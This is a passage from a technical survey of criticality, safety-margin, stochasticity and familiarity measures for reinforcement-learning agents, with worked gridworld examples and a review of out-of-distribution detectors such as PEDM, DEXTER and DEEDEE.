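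A third group of definitions uses the variance of the Q-values across actions. In *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, Spielberg and Azaria (2018) treat the criticality of a state as proportional to this variance under the best possible policy. In *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020) use the variance during training so that the agent takes its best-known action in critical states and explores elsewhere.

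Variance can miss a state with one fatal action among many harmless ones. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022) describes a driving situation in which most changes of speed and small turns of the wheel make no real difference, so the variance may be low even though the state is critical. To see the size of the effect in the gridworld, suppose the agent in dry cell B had sixteen more actions, all of which bump it into the wall.

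| Measure in cell B | Four actions | Twenty actions |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 19 | 19 |
| Best minus average | 5.40 | 1.80 |
| Variance over actions | 62.0 | 15.6 |

The pit is equally close and deadly in both columns. Of the measures, only the best-minus-worst gap stays the same, but it is also the most sensitive to a single bad estimate.

Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it, rather than treating all actions as equally likely. This would raise the criticality of a state in which the agent is likely to do something disastrous, but it lowers the criticality if the agent has learned to avoid the disaster. For example, if the agent moves right with probability 0.97 and makes each other move with probability 0.01, the weighted variance in the four-action cell is only 3.6.

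### Agents that stop recognising the stakes

All these measures depend on Q-values for actions that a good agent seldom takes. *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) examines how those values change during training in Deep Q-Network agents. It tracks criticality, measured as the plain variance of the Q-values over all actions.

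In their first task, the agent crosses a square field to a goal worth +10. A gap 0.3 units high lies between two cliffs in the middle, and falling off a cliff gives −1. Each step covers 0.5 units, so any step up or down inside the gap is a fall. The researchers trained ten agents for 2,000 episodes. Five reduced their random exploration on a fixed schedule, and the other five only when their average reward improved.

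Both groups earned similar rewards by the end and had visited the gap about equally often, roughly 5,700 and 6,000 times. But in the example criticality maps from the fixed schedule, the gap stood out early in training and then faded, while in those from the adaptive schedule it remained visible. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues describe the fading as unlearning. An agent trained on the fixed schedule still crosses the gap safely, but its Q-values no longer show how much the choice of action matters there.

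They found a similar pattern in simulated motorway driving, where they tested the agents on four hand-made scenes with little room for error. Under the fixed schedule, criticality rose for about 1,000 episodes and then declined in all four scenes, even as the reward kept improving. Under the adaptive schedule, criticality held steady or increased in three scenes and declined in the fourth.

The researchers' explanation is that an agent needs varied experience of critical states, including the consequences of wrong actions. Their records only partly fit this explanation. Inside the gap, the fixed-schedule agents lost the information even though they had tried the fatal moves more evenly than the adaptive agents, which strongly preferred left and right. The adaptive agents had longer episodes, so some other feature of their experience may have been responsible. With only five agents per schedule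 in each task, the cause remains uncertain.

The measure may also be flawed. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues point out that a high variance could reflect an agent's uncertainty about its Q-values rather than how much the choice of action matters, so some of the early criticality may have been noise that training removed. To find out, someone would have to measure how much reward a wrong action actually loses and compare it with the agent's estimate.

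### True criticality

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, provide such a measurement. They define the true criticality of a moment as the return that the agent loses, on average, if it takes n random actions in a row and then goes back to its policy:

c(t,n) = E[return under the policy] − E[return after n random actions from time t]

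At each random step, every action is equally likely, including the one the agent would have chosen. With one random step (n = 1), the measure equals V(s) minus the average of the true Q-values. If the agent always takes its best action, Huang and colleagues compare this same quantity with their threshold, but they calculate it from the agent's estimates, while Grushin and colleagues measure what happens.

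Larger values of n can reveal dangers several steps away. In cell A on a dry floor, one random move reduces the agent's return by 0.79 on average, because the agent can recover from any of the four moves. Two random moves reduce it by 3.42, because they may take the agent into the pit by way of cell B or the start.

To measure the loss in a video game, the program saves the game at the chosen moment and lets the agent play normally for 459 steps. It stops there because, with a discount factor of 0.99, later rewards would count for less than 1% of their original size. The program then reloads the game and repeats the run with random actions in the first n steps. It does this at least ten times, and continues until the average loss is accurate to within 0.2 with 95% confidence. This is far too slow for live use, and it requires a simulator that can return to an earlier moment or replay a run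 exactly.

For live use, Grushin and colleagues rely on a cheap substitute, which they call proxy criticality. It can be any quantity that the agent's networks provide immediately and that tends to rise with true criticality. They tested two agents on each of two Atari games, the table-tennis game Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. For agents trained with APE-X, a relative of the Deep Q-Network, the proxy was the best-minus-worst Q-gap. For those trained with A3C, an actor-critic method, it was

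log(largest action probability) − log(smallest action probability)

The logarithm makes this quite different from SRI's probability version. If a policy is a softmax of the Q-values, the difference in logarithms is exactly the Q-gap divided by the temperature, so in dry cell B it would be 19 at a temperature of 1. It is 3.5 for the probabilities 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.01, and 0 for four equal ones, which is the distinction SRI hoped to draw. A drawback is that it depends on very small probabilities. The agent would almost never take an action with a probability of one in ten thousand or one in a billion, but compared with a near-certain action, the first gives a proxy of about 9 and the second about 21.

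The proxies tracked true criticality only loosely. In Beamrider, a single random action did little harm to the A3C agent unless the proxy was above 5, and did none at many moments when the proxy was high. Sixteen random actions usually did some harm even when the proxy was about 1. In Pong, true criticality did not consistently rise with the proxy. The A3C agent won by an average of more than 20 points out of a possible 21, but its network seemed to underestimate the importance of situations with a proxy between 4 and 8, so near-perfect play does not guarantee that an agent's estimates of criticality are accurate.

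Earlier tests of such measures would often have missed this error, because researchers usually forced bad actions at the moments with the highest scores and checked whether the reward dropped. That can expose false alarms, but not critical moments with low scores. Grushin and colleagues took one moment from each of 1,000 episodes, choosing half the moments at random and the other half to cover the whole range of proxy values.

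### Safety margins

A proxy value of 5 means little to an operator, so Grushin and colleagues convert it into a number of mistakes. The operator first sets a tolerance, ζ, the largest acceptable loss of return. The safety margin is the largest n for which n random actions, or any smaller number, would reduce the return by no more than ζ on average. With a tolerance of 1, cell A on a dry floor has a margin of 1, because one random move reduces the return by 0.79 on average and two reduce it by 3.42. Cell B has a margin of 0.

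A live system can't measure these losses, so it uses the proxy to look up the margin. For each proxy value and each number of random actions n, the researchers used the recorded moments to estimate an upper limit on true criticality that would hold 95% of the time. They then adjusted the limits so that a higher proxy value never had a lower limit for the same n. If the limit for four random actions is below the tolerance and the limit for eight is above it, the system reports a margin of four. The researchers tested only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions, so the reported margin can be lower than necessary.

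On 200 held-out moments, before that last adjustment, the limits held in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the agent and n. This is close to the intended 95%, but it doesn't show that the margins are informative. A proxy unrelated to the stakes would give about the same margin at every moment, so its limits could hold 95% of the time without helping anyone decide when to watch the agent.

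In a more demanding test, the researchers checked whether the margins shrink before something goes wrong. Over 100 episodes of Beamrider, they compared the margins just before the agent lost its ship with the average margin over all moments.

| Tolerance | Agent | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | APE-X | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | A3C | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
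| 1.0 | APE-X | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| 1.0 | A3C | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

The A3C agent's margin was well below its average four steps before the loss, while the APE-X agent's stayed close to normal until the last two steps. In both cases, the drop comes a fraction of a second before the ship is destroyed. It is useful for finding the decisive moments in a recording, but gives a person watching live very little notice.

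Just before the loss, the proxy was in the top 5% of its values in 47% of cases for A3C and 22% for APE-X. Chance would give 5%, so both proxies are informative. Grushin and colleagues conclude from the A3C figure that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of an agent's errors. This is optimistic, because it assumes that the ship could still escape at the last step and that the supervisor would find the right move in time. It also relies on the better of the two results, and there is no comparable result for Pong, where the agents rarely lost a point.

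### Whether random actions are the right comparison

The researchers considered replacing the agent's choice with the action it ranks worst instead of a random one. They rejected this because that action may be harmless, which would make a critical moment look safe. Their shorter paper, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, first presented in 2023, explains that the policy may not detect its own failings, so it shouldn't be used to define what counts as a mistake.

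They also rejected variance, using an example with 21 actions. If the agent's choice earns 100 and the other twenty earn −100, the variance is about 1,814. If the rewards instead run from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, it is about 3,667. But ignoring the policy loses about twice as much reward in the first case, so variance ranks the two situations in the wrong order.

Random actions still give strange results when the policy is bad. Suppose an agent in the dry grid has learned the best move everywhere except at the start, where it steps into the pit. Its return is −10, while one random move followed by its usual policy would return −5.18 on average. True criticality is therefore −4.82 where the agent most needs help. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that the proxy should usually remain high here, because the agent learned it from similar situations in which its choice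 did matter. The Beamrider results give this some support. But the warning then works because the proxy differs from the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

Comparing random actions with the best possible policy would remove the paradox, but nobody has such a policy for a task like Beamrider, and having one would leave little need for the agent. A stronger agent or a skilled person could serve as an imperfect substitute.

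Real mistakes also tend to be less random than this test assumes. An agent that misjudges the position of an obstacle will probably steer the wrong way for many steps in a row, whereas random turns to the left and right partly cancel out. Eight consistent errors could do far more damage than eight random ones, so a margin of 8 doesn't mean that the agent can make eight such mistakes and stay within the tolerance. The margin also depends on how many of the available actions are harmless. In the version of cell B with twenty actions, one random action lowers the return by 1.80 instead of 5.40, so at a tolerance of 2 the margin rises from 0 to at least 1.

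A developer could choose the comparison to match the failure the operator fears. Random actions reasonably model a faulty control link, and the worst available action better models an attacker. To model an agent that misreads its surroundings, the developer could feed it a wrong observation for n steps and measure the loss. Every version would still measure the loss in the agent's own reward. If the designer had mistyped the pit's reward as +10, true criticality would count a random move away from the pit as a large loss.

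## Stochasticity: randomness in the outcome

Riskiness compares the average outcomes of different actions, but a single action can also turn out differently from one attempt to the next, as moving right does in the wet cell. SRI designed Stochasticity to capture this variation. Sequeira and Gervasio describe it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and suggest using it to find regions where the same behaviour can lead to different results. For the Breakout agent, they compute it from the agent's learned distributions of returns.

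### How an agent learns a distribution of returns

The Breakout agent uses an algorithm that Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) introduced in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. The random return Z of an action follows a recursive equation like the one for Q-values:

Z(s,a) = r + γZ(s′,a′)

Here the equals sign means that both sides have the same probability distribution.

The network gives a probability to each of 51 fixed returns, which run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. To learn from a move, the program takes the distribution for the best action in the next state, multiplies every return by γ and adds the reward. The results rarely match the fixed returns, so the program splits each result's probability between the two nearest fixed returns, giving more to the nearer. It treats results above 10 as 10 and those below −10 as −10. The program then trains the network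 to predict these probabilities.

In the wet gridworld, a safe crossing from cell B has a return of 9, halfway between the fixed returns 8.8 and 9.2. After enough crossings, the network should give 8.8 and 9.2 a probability of 0.45 each and −10 a probability of 0.1, so the mean is still 7.1.

The splitting also adds some spread. On a dry floor, the return from cell A is exactly 8.1. But the program calculates it from the two returns stored for B, and assigns probabilities of 0.1 to 7.6, 0.55 to 8.0 and 0.35 to 8.4. The spread grows as values pass further back from the goal. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised to find that their agents' distributions often looked like bell curves, although the Atari games they used are deterministic. They think this happens because the algorithm combines discounting with a fixed set of returns.

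Developers also often have to readjust the fixed range for tasks with larger or smaller rewards, according to *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Later methods use quantiles, which fix the probabilities and learn the returns. For example, a network might learn the return that one attempt in ten will fall below.

### From a distribution to a score

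SRI summarises each distribution with an index that Robert Leik proposed in 1966 to measure consensus. Suppose there are K possible returns in increasing order. Let cₖ be the probability of getting the k-th return or a lower one, and let dₖ be the smaller of cₖ and 1 − cₖ. Then

D = 2(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) / (K − 1)

Stochasticity = 1 − 4|D − 0.5|

The program calculates this for every action and takes the average.

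Suppose an action has five possible returns, −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10, each with a probability of 0.2. The values of c are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the values of d are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The values of d add up to 1.2, which makes D and Stochasticity both 0.6.

| Probabilities of −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 | D | Stochasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
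| 0.25, 0, 0, 0, 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

A coin flip between the best and the worst outcome gets the same score as complete certainty. An operator also couldn't tell a 10% chance of disaster from a 40% chance, because both score −0.2. These results follow from the printed formula, and the toolkit's code could differ from it.

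This problem comes from SRI's second step, which treats a D of 0.5 as the maximum, and not from Leik's index itself. *Calculate ordinal dispersion*, Ruedin's manual page for a program that computes the index, gives D as 0 when everything falls in one category and 1 when half falls at each extreme. SRI probably uses 0.5 because an even spread has a D close to 0.5 when there are many categories. An even spread over 51 returns has a Stochasticity of 0.96. Using 2D − 1 as the second step would keep the scale from −1 to 1 and give the coin flip the highest score.

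D is also the average distance of the returns from their median, divided by half the width of the range. For the Breakout agent, half the width is 10, so Stochasticity peaks when the average distance is 5. The score therefore depends on the range the developers chose. If they had used −20 to 20, a coin flip between −10 and 10 would score 1 instead of −1.

This flaw probably did not affect SRI's Breakout results, because the game gives no negative rewards. Returns below 0 are also impossible in Space Invaders, and Bellemare and colleagues found that their agent assigned them almost no probability there. If the Breakout agent learned the same, its predicted returns all lie between 0 and 10, D cannot exceed 0.5, and the score rises with the spread as intended. The flaw could matter a great deal in the gridworld, where the pit gives a reward of −10.

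The average over actions can be misleading in any game because it weights every action equally. Suppose the agent's preferred action has a certain outcome, while each of the other three has an even chance of returning 0 or 10. Stochasticity is then 0.5, even though the agent would never take any of the three uncertain actions.

Sequeira and Gervasio report that the mean score was below 0.5 for both Breakout and Hopper, and conclude that these tasks are very deterministic. That threshold is lenient, since even a coin flip between 0 and 7.5 scores about 0.5. The Breakout score also covers uncertainty about all future reward, while the Hopper score covers only a single step. Hopper's score is calculated from the agent's predictions of the next observation and reward, using a coefficient of variation in place of D.

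### What else can spread the returns

Chance in the environment, such as the wet floor, is only one of the reasons why a learned distribution may be wide.

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues point out in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* that sampling actions at random makes the return vary, just as random rewards and transitions do. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) counts all three as aleatoric uncertainty. An operator can remove the randomness from action sampling by having the agent always take its most likely action, but this doesn't make the rewards or transitions less random. Less of the randomness from action sampling enters the Breakout agent's distributions, because its training assumes that it will always take the action it currently rates best. However, that action can change during training, and Bellemare and colleagues list the changing policy among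 the sources of apparent randomness in Atari.

Information the agent cannot observe has a similar effect. In Pong, the exact timing of rewards depends on internal registers of the game machine, which do not appear on the screen. Bellemare and colleagues plotted an agent's distribution over five consecutive frames and found two peaks, which they read as the agent's belief that the reward was still to come. The agent's observation doesn't include past rewards, so the agent kept predicting the reward after receiving it. More training cannot remove this uncertainty, but adding the missing information to the agent's observation could.

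Finally, the network may not have learned the distribution properly, as the audit in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* found in simplified Atari games. An untrained network may give almost equal probability to all 51 returns, which scores 0.96, so its output can look like extreme randomness. Splitting the probabilities also raises the score. In a long, fully predictable task with a discount factor of 0.99 and returns around 5, it would build up a standard deviation of nearly 1, making stochasticity about −0.7 instead of −1, even with perfect training.

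### Seventy identical runs of Breakout

When Sequeira and Gervasio grouped the Breakout traces by their average scores, the group with the highest Stochasticity contained 70 traces. In all of them, the agent destroyed the bricks at both sides of the wall, and the ball then bounced above it and destroyed the rest. They tentatively suggest that the agent's actions have no effect while the ball is up there, so the agent receives different rewards in what seems to be the same situation.

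All seventy of these traces lasted 740 steps, scored 359 points and had the same number of lives. If chance had influenced the ball or the agent's moves, it would have been almost impossible for all seventy to match. An operator who took the high stochasticity score as a warning of an unpredictable result would have been wrong each time.

Hidden information could still explain the score, as the researchers suggest, but the agent's four frames show how the ball is moving and which bricks remain, and these largely determine when the next brick will break. The network may not have learned to use this information. An analyst could check by training a side model to predict the return from the same frames. Success on new runs would mean that the information was available and the agent had failed to use it. The runs would have to differ from one another, since a model could memorise seventy identical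 ones.

The group also had the highest mean Value, which may account for part of its Stochasticity. If returns cannot fall below 0, their average distance from the median cannot exceed their mean. A situation with a mean return of 1 therefore has a Stochasticity of at most −0.6, however random the game is, while one with a mean return of 5 can reach 1. A fairer comparison would use only situations with similar mean returns.

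The fixed range may also distort the score. The agent earned almost half a point per step in these traces. If it trained on the game's raw points with a discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward at that rate would give a return of about 48. The network would have counted every return above 10 as 10, hiding any differences between them.

### Separating chance from ignorance

A single learned distribution doesn't show how much of its spread more training would remove. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* that the distribution's variance should eventually settle on the aleatoric uncertainty, but this doesn't help if we don't know whether the agent has learned enough. They combine distributional learning with an ensemble, and SRI's Familiarity score is also based on disagreement among an ensemble's members.

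Their starting point is a formula from 2020 by Clements and colleagues. Each network in the ensemble predicts the same set of quantiles:

aleatoric = variance, across quantiles, of the networks' average prediction

epistemic = average, across quantiles, of the variance between networks

The two add up to the total variance of all the predictions. Suppose there are two networks with two quantiles each.

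| Network 1 | Network 2 | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 25 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 0 | 25 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, both networks predict a coin flip between 0 and 10. In the second, one predicts 0 with certainty and the other predicts 10 with certainty. Pooling the predictions would give the same distribution in both cases, but the formula distinguishes them. It can miss errors that the networks share, as in the third row, where it gives zero for both kinds of uncertainty even if the true return is 10 and both networks are wrong.

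Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore add the squared distance between the average prediction and the return that the network is training towards. This catches shared errors, but it can also count randomness as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an agent has learned perfectly that a state leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability, with no reward on the way and no discounting. The version they use for Atari compares every possible target with every predicted return, which gives a mean squared difference of 50. Subtracting the aleatoric uncertainty of 25 leaves an epistemic uncertainty of 25, although the agent has nothing left to learn.

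This matters less for their own purpose, which is to choose the past experiences from which an agent should learn again. The usual method favours steps with large temporal-difference errors, so it keeps returning to random events that the agent can never predict. Their method uses the ratio of the two uncertainties:

priority = ½ log(1 + epistemic / aleatoric)

In the coin-flip example the ratio is 1, and it would still be 1 if the outcomes were 0 and 1,000. Large random rewards therefore don't get a high priority just for being large.

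They first tested the method on a choice among five options with the same mean reward but different amounts of noise. Because they had set the means, they could compare the method with an ideal one that used the true error of each estimate. The two performed about equally well. Counting how often the agent had tried each option worked less well, because an average takes longer to learn when the rewards are noisy. The usual method did worst and spent too much of its training on the noisiest options.

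They then trained ensembles of ten on 57 Atari games. The median score was higher than with the usual method, even when that method also used an ensemble of distributional networks, but results were worse in a few games, including Breakout. These experiments show that the estimates are useful for training, but not that the method separated the two kinds of uncertainty correctly, because the true uncertainties in the Atari games were unknown.

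On a graphics processor, the ensemble took only 12% longer per training iteration in Pong than a single distributional network, but on an ordinary processor it took 60% longer. The networks shared everything except their final outputs to limit the extra computation. However, a mistake in the shared layers can affect every prediction at once, and disagreement between the predictions will not reveal it.

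Epistemic uncertainty is still hard to estimate. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) studied networks that estimate both a value and the uncertainty of that estimate. It found problems with representing this uncertainty and with passing it back from later states to earlier ones. On an artificial prediction task, the quality of the estimates depended on the assumptions built into the network before training.

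A direct test of the separation would need a task in which the experimenter controls both the randomness of outcomes and the agent's experience. In the gridworld, the experimenter could set the probability of slipping in cell B and vary the number of crossings in training. As crossings increase, the aleatoric estimate should level off at the variance the floor produces, while the epistemic estimate should fall towards zero. The experimenter could then make the floor more slippery without retraining the agent. If cell B looked the same, neither estimate would change there, because the agent's networks would still reflect the floor it trained on.

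## Familiarity: how well the agent knows its situation

SRI designed Familiarity to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from lack of experience. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest using it to find parts of the environment that the agent has hardly explored, where it may need more training or a person's help.

### From visit counts to an ensemble

An older and simpler measure, which SRI used in its Frogger experiments, is the number of times the agent has visited a state. A count is easy to interpret. If the gridworld agent has crossed the wet cell n times, its estimate of the chance of a fall has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / n), which is 0.03 after 100 crossings and 0.003 after 10,000.

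Counts are no use for images, however, because the exact same image almost never appears twice. If a single pixel in the Breakout agent's frames changes by one shade, the count drops to 0, even if the agent has seen thousands of similar frames. Hopper's positions and speeds cause the same problem because they are continuous numbers.

Familiarity replaces the count with an ensemble of K models that predict the next state from the current state and action. The fewer similar examples they have had, the more their predictions depend on their random starting weights and on which examples each one received. The score measures how closely they agree:

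Familiarity(t) = 1 − (2 / K²) · Σ d(sⁱ, sʲ)

Here sⁱ is the next state that model i predicts, and d is a distance that ranges from 0 to 1. The sum runs over every combination of i and j, so it counts each pair of models twice and also includes each model's distance from itself. Sequeira and Gervasio use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two predictions.

Suppose someone opens a door above cell B after training, and the agent goes through it into a new room. If we number columns from the left and rows from the bottom, B is (2, 2) and the agent is now at (2, 3). It moves right, and one model predicts that it will arrive at (3, 3), another at (2, 2) and a third at (1, 3).

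| Predictions compared | Cosine distance | Distance of 1 for any two different cells |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) and (2, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 3) and (1, 3) | 0.106 | 1 |
| (2, 2) and (1, 3) | 0.106 | 1 |
| **Familiarity** | **0.91** | **−0.33** |

With the cosine distance, the sum is 2 × 0.211 = 0.42, and Familiarity is 1 − (2/9) × 0.42 = 0.91. The score is close to its maximum even though the models predict three different cells, because the cosine distance compares only the directions of the predictions, not their sizes. The cells (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie in the same direction from the origin, so the distance between them is 0. The distance would also be 0 if one model predicted positions and speeds for a robot that were all ten times as large as another model's.

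In the right-hand column, the three models disagree as much as they can, but the score is −0.33 instead of −1. K of the K² comparisons are between a model and itself and always give 0, so the lowest possible score is 2/K − 1. This minimum is 0 for two models and −0.6 for five. Dividing by K(K − 1) instead of K² would make it −1 for an ensemble of any size.

The cosine distance can narrow the range of familiarity scores further. When observations include negative numbers, such as a robot's speeds, the distance runs from 0 to 2, and the program has to halve it to fit the formula. Familiarity then cannot fall below 0, however many models there are, and five predictions in random directions would score about 0.2 on average. An alarm set for scores below 0, the middle of the scale, would never go off.

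The formula also leaves out the reward, although the models predict it. If they all predicted the same next cell, but some predicted a reward of +10 there and others −10, Familiarity would still be 1.

### Hopper's high score

Hopper, the only one of SRI's agents with an ensemble, had a mean Familiarity close to 1. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that the agent has plenty of experience with how its environment behaves. The problems with the cosine distance do not affect this result, because Hopper's models predict probability distributions. The program compared these using a divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. But many divergences have no upper limit, so how close the scores are to 1 depends partly on how the divergences are scaled to the range from 0 to 1.

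The conclusion is plausible, but the result is weak evidence that the score works. All 1,000 traces show the finished policy hopping in the simulator where the ensemble learned, so the robot mostly visited states that training had covered. A faulty score that was always 1 would have given the same result. A proper test would put the robot in situations it had not met, such as starting on its side or with its torso weight doubled, and check whether Familiarity fell.

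Other researchers have run similar tests on other agents. They call the task out-of-distribution detection, which means finding situations unlike those in training.

### Ensembles against dropout

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test in a gridworld of 12 by 4 cells with a wall between its halves. The agent always started on the left and had to reach a target on the right. The researchers created unfamiliar states by swapping the two sides. They measured uncertainty in the agent's value estimates, not in predictions of the next state.

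One group of agents used an ensemble of ten output layers that shared the rest of the network. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off a few of a network's units. Running the same input through the network ten times, with different units off each time, gives ten estimates, and their spread measures the uncertainty.

Over 10,000 training episodes, the ensembles became more certain in the ordinary grid and stayed less certain in the mirrored one. Dropout's uncertainty sometimes rose with training, and at times it was higher in the ordinary grid than in the mirrored one. Adding the output of a random, untrained network to the ensembles' estimates helped them separate the two grids better. These results are averages over whole episodes, so they don't show how well an operator could judge a single step.

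Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried more tasks. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Pendulum it swings a pole upright. After training, they changed physical constants such as gravity or the length of the pole, and kept the versions in which the agent failed. They also tested DropConnect, which switches off random connections instead of units. These are the best AUROC scores that each method achieved on any version, where 0.5 is chance:

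| Method | Cartpole | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.619 |
| DropConnect | 0.992 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.780 | 0.727 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro favour ensembles overall, partly because their scores varied least between repetitions. The table supports this for Cartpole but not for Pendulum. Best scores also overstate how well every method performs. For example, the ensemble scored only 0.833 on Cartpole with ten times normal gravity.

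### Comparing predictions with what happens

A program can also check an ensemble's predictions against the state that actually follows, rather than measure how much the models agree. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) built a detector called PEDM that does this, described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Five models each predict a distribution over the next state, and the program draws 200 samples from each. The anomaly score is the error of the sample closest to the actual next state. This allows for chance, because an outcome counts as normal if any of the 1,000 samples came near it.

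The researchers tested PEDM on four simulated tasks: Cartpole, a running robot called HalfCheetah, and two robot arms, Reacher and Pusher. Partway through each run, they changed the weight of the body, altered the agent's commands or pushed on the robot. PEDM's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 for severe disturbances, which changed the original values by up to 100%. It did little better than chance on minor disturbances, which changed the values by 1%, but these hardly affected the agents' rewards, so missing them did little harm.

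The same paper contains the closest available test of SRI's approach. Haider and colleagues replaced the prediction error with the spread of the 1,000 samples, which they could compute without knowing the outcome.

| AUROC, severe disturbances | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest prediction error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Spread of the predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

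The spread also includes the randomness that each model expects, so it isn't the same as Familiarity. Still, a chance-level result on two of four tasks is evidence against a score based on disagreement. Haider and colleagues suspect that the models often make similar, overconfident mistakes in anomalous states.

Another, simpler reason is that disagreement depends only on the current observation and action. When someone changes the robot's weight, the next observation and action may still be ordinary, so disagreement can rise only once the change has pushed the agent into unusual states. On Cartpole, the agent lost only 2% of its reward under severe disturbances, so it probably stayed in familiar states throughout.

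### Changed observations and changed dynamics

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes, such as a dirty camera, from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment responds, such as a change in gravity. In the gridworld, a broken sensor that reported the cell (9, 9) would probably make an ensemble disagree. A sensor that reported C when the agent was in B would not, because C is familiar. A newly oiled floor wouldn't make the ensemble disagree either, as long as the agent stayed in cells it knew.

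Nasvytis and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too easy because they mostly used disturbances that were independent at each step, whereas dust on a lens causes the same error repeatedly. They trained agents with random noise. Partway through each test run, they made the noise at each step depend on earlier noise, without increasing its strength. The noise affected only the observations in some environments and changed the state itself in others.

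PEDM, the leading detector at the time, did little better than chance because it judges each step separately, and each step still looked normal. Its average AUROC was 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the state (chance is 0.5). The main exception was one type of noise in Reacher's observations, where it averaged 0.84.

Nasvytis and colleagues propose DEXTER, a detector that analyzes the last ten observations together. It calculates hundreds of statistics for each variable, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values, and passes them to an isolation forest, which splits data at random and treats points as unusual if a few splits separate them from the rest. DEXTER had the best score in 28 of the 30 settings with noisy observations or states. With strong noise in Cartpole's observations, it scored 0.93 and 0.90 for the two types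 of correlation, compared with 0.60 and 0.55 for PEDM.

On severe disturbances of the older kind, PEDM did better than DEXTER instead. When a strong force pushed the pole in Cartpole, PEDM scored 1.0 and DEXTER 0.56. Nasvytis and colleagues also gave both detectors an alarm that adds up unusual scores over time. On Cartpole's five severe disturbances, PEDM's alarm took between one and three steps on average to go off, while DEXTER's took at least 50. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

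A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm, however. When a strong force pushed the arm in Reacher, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98, but its alarm almost never went off before the run ended. AUROC measures only whether disturbed steps tend to score higher than normal ones. A useful alarm also depends on a well-chosen threshold, which the researchers had to set using only normal runs.

### Two statistics in place of hundreds

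Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, cut DEXTER's 794 statistics per variable to two. The first is the mean of the last ten values, which reveals a lasting shift. The second measures how similar the latest value is to the other nine:

similarity = 1.5 × exp(−D / σ²)

D is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each of the others, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as D grows. A steady signal gives a similarity near 1.5, and one that fluctuates gives a lower value. DEEDEE then uses isolation forests the same way DEXTER does.

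On the correlated noise, DEEDEE scored higher than PEDM in 23 of 24 settings. It beat DEXTER in 16 and tied with it in one. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER, hence the paper's claim of a 600-fold saving. PEDM, which uses learned models, took four minutes, about 110 times as long as DEEDEE.

DEEDEE detected changes in dynamics less well. On the five severe disturbances in Reacher, it scored between 0.65 and 0.72. PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on four of them and 0.56 on the other.

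The results for Pusher look better but are hard to trust. DEEDEE scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on nine of the ten disturbances, and did no better on severe ones than on changes of 1%. If it were responding to the disturbances, it should score higher on the severe ones. It may instead be telling late steps from early ones. That could be enough to score well, because the disturbance always begins partway through a run, and Haider and colleagues note that Pusher's arm first moves to a stable position and then stays there.

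*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) introduced a way to remove this effect by pairing each disturbed run with a normal run from the same starting conditions and comparing the two at the same time step. With this correction, the AUROC of one detector on a simulated lunar lander fell from 0.90 to 0.54.

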